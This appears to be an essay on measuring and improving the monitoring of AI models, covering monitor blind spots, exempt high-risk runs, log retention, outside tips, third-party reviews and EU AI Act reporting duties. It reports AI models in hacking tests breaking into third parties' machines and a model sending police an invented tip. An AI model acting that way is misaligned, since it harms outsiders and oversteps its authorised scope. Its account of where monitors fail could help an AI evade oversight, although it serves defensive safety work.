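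A company should also run all its monitors on the same seeded cases and count how often they fail together. If two monitors each catch 90% of cases and fail independently, three or more of 60 cases would get past both only about 2% of the time. If that happens, the company should stop quoting a combined catch rate of 99%, because that figure assumes independence.

### Gaps fall where the risk is high

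Some work, such as testing how well a model hacks, requires an exemption from the usual safeguards. These exempt runs are more likely than ordinary ones to cause harm, so the runs missing from monitoring are not a random sample of all runs.

Suppose that runs exempt from monitoring make up 2% of a company's traffic but 30% of its harmful events, and that monitoring catches 90% of the harmful events in all other runs. Weighting by traffic gives a detection probability of 88%, but the true figure is 63%.

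Anthropic had spent the spring of 2026 strengthening its security, including the monitoring of its own coding agents. It wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the transcripts. The models with their hacking safeguards off therefore received less scrutiny than many ordinary coding agents.

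Platforms that are exempt from blocking should still have their classifier flags recorded. On the contractor platforms, a single setting turned off both blocking and recording, so nobody could look up which messages the classifiers would have stopped. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, Anthropic could have reviewed the flags each week.

Each exemption also needs a substitute monitor suited to the work. In a hacking test, blocking every hacking command would defeat the purpose, but a monitor can still stop the run when the model contacts a machine outside the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use such a monitor and to give it the exercise's permitted scope. Someone should also be responsible for the exemption and set an end date, because a temporary setting can otherwise last eleven months.

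### Later investigators will ask new questions

In July, Anthropic asked which of its tests had led to break-ins. By September, it was asking whether Mythos 5 had really believed that its targets were simulated. Answering that required replaying the run from chosen points, which Anthropic could do because it had kept the full transcript. It could not have replayed the run from a summary saying "model attacked external host".

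In October, Anthropic reported less serious actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create and carry out examples of how to interact with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The message went to spam and did not reach the investigation. The model's instructions had prohibited several sensitive actions, but not submitting forms. A company searching for break-ins would have had no reason to flag this run, and if it had kept only the flagged transcripts, it could not have found the run later.

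Companies should keep raw records, at least for their riskiest runs, where the agents can't alter them. They should also keep exposure counts, such as how many runs had a working internet connection and how many had an impossible task, and record which model and safeguards each run used.

A log of the monitoring itself should show when each monitor was running, over which channels, and with what settings.

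How long transcripts are kept also matters. The January 2026 break-in came to light in August, and the oldest contractor conversations were about eleven months old when Anthropic closed the gap. A six-month retention limit would have deleted the transcript of the break-in and the contractor conversations from nearly half of those eleven months.

### Outsiders may notice first

In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web. Nearly all the exposure therefore came before the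 tip, so a tip a week earlier would have reduced it far more than a faster response.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search in July, and METR's need for records led to the discovery of the January incident. But outsiders can't reliably replace internal monitoring, since the victims Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

A company should publish an address for reports, give a named person on each shift the power to stop a run, and record how long each report takes to reach that person. It should also tell possible victims what signs to look for, since a firm that sees strange log-ins may not guess that an AI test caused them.

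Internal alerts need the same treatment, as OpenAI's partial repair in early July showed. An alert does nothing until somebody reads it, and as the system came under strain in the spring, Anthropic's reviewers could not deal with flagged training environments as fast as new ones arrived.

Monitoring is safer if an alert stops the run by default, so that a person has to act before it can continue. Anthropic's new live classifier works this way during tests. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If nobody is on duty, the result is a lost test run.

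### What the developers have changed

Besides the live classifier, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of its staff's use of AI agents. In October it restricted internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked, according to Exame.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to certain practices. Before each evaluation, testers should have the model look for ways out under close human supervision, and confirm that the environment is sealed. They should also check that each task can be solved, and write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Falsely telling the model that it has no access gives it a reason to doubt that what it reaches is real.

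OpenAI paused some work with its most capable models in September and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites…* (2026). OpenAI has also been trying to secure its training environment, and METR has tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents. In *AI #192*, thezvi summed up the result as "More work left to do".

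Outsiders can check some of these changes more easily than others. An independent tester could attempt an escape in Anthropic's new environment and see whether the classifier stops it. It is much harder to verify that offline monitoring covers "most" internal use, because that requires a complete list of internal uses. The contractor platforms show that such a list can be wrong. Partners' compliance is also hard to verify without access to each partner's systems.

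Anthropic also chooses what to publish. thezvi welcomed the August report on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the report, and published the model's criticism that the company had fully redacted an informative incident it could have described in more general terms. Readers therefore know about the omission but still can't judge the incident.

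METR has more access than most outsiders, and Anthropic says it will give six of METR's staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. But the companies decide who gets such access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from their report, arguing that this evidence could help competitors. That may be true, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

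### Inferring low risk from few incidents

Companies and reviewers often treat a period without known incidents as evidence of safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developers. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

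It is reasonable to take a period with no reported incidents as evidence that no major incident occurred, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely anyone was to notice one. If the probability of a major incident was initially 20%, a period with no reports lowers it to about 2% if the detection probability was 90%, but only to about 11% if it was 50%.

In January, during a test, an early version of the model that METR later reviewed broke into a third party's machine. Because this happened in a test, it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But nobody knew about the break-in when METR wrote its review in March, and it would have been relevant to how the model behaves when its task goes wrong.

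Anthropic uses a similar inference in its *Risk Report* (2026), which claims that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies) that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic raised its rating for this area from very low to low because of the incidents in hacking tests, although it wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web.

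In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

The agreement between METR and Anthropic is weaker support than two separate investigations would be. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence, but they could not look for incidents Anthropic had missed, so any such incidents would be missing from both assessments. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

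METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews cover different risks, so the wider access may not explain why METR disagreed. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers need at least this information to judge any outside review.

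### The EU's logging and reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in medical devices, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

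The supplier of a high-risk system must also report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is normally 15 days after the supplier becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

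Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separately, since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty may not cover a break-in during a test if the intruder damages nothing and the victim never notices.

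A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives the company little reason to look for incidents. Suppose two companies each cause 20 serious incidents a year. One detects 80% of them and files 16 reports, while the other detects 10% and files two. The second company spends less on monitoring, faces fewer investigations and appears eight times safer.

The Act partly corrects for this by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically. But it doesn't set a minimum detection probability, so a supplier could follow a documented plan and still find very little. The risk that a victim or journalist will reveal an incident gives companies another reason to look, but that risk is lowest for harms that outsiders can't see.

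Regulators could give companies more reason to look for incidents by requiring them to publish the results of seeded tests next to their incident counts. Someone independent should choose the planted cases, because this requirement would give companies a motive to plant easy ones. Regulators could create the same incentive by judging a company by the upper limit of its estimated incident count, as Hawaii does with dead bats, or by setting a fixed penalty for unexplained gaps in monitoring, like the rule for power-plant emissions.

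### Privacy and cost

Conversations with AI systems can include medical problems, business secrets and confessions, and keeping them all for years would make them a tempting target for thieves and governments. EU data-protection law also limits how long companies can keep personal data.

Much of the monitoring described here doesn't require customers' conversations. Seeded tests use invented cases, and exposure counts can record that a run had internet access without recording what anyone wrote. A company can keep records of its own tests longer than any others. All four of Anthropic's known break-ins occurred in such tests, although the test transcripts can still contain victims' data.

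To reduce the intrusion on customers' privacy, a company can screen conversations with software first, let staff read only flagged conversations and a small random sample, and log each time someone opens one. It can also delete ordinary conversations sooner than high-risk ones. Some intrusion will remain, and earlier deletion will leave some later questions unanswerable. A company that chooses privacy over retention should record that choice, so that nobody later takes the missing records as evidence that no incidents occurred.

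The work required is a stronger objection to large audits than to the other measures. Running sixty seeded tests, listing exemptions and logging when monitors were down all take little work. Stratified sampling cut the audit in the earlier example from 600,000 records to 37,500, but people would still need more than 3,000 hours to review them at five minutes each. AI reviewers can reduce that work, as Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts suggests, but someone has to measure what they miss and check whether they share the monitors' weaknesses.

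Checking false alarms can cost more than running the monitor. A monitor with 99.9% specificity flags 10,000 of every 10 million harmless records, which would take over 800 hours to check. A company can reduce this work by raising the alert threshold, but it should then repeat the seeded tests, because a higher threshold usually lowers sensitivity.

A small company may not have enough records for any of these calculations. If it runs an AI agent 5,000 times a year, and one run in 100,000 causes serious harm, it would see an average of one case every 20 years. It would learn more by pooling exposure counts and incidents with other users of the same model, if they all use the same definitions, and by running seeded tests on its own alerts.
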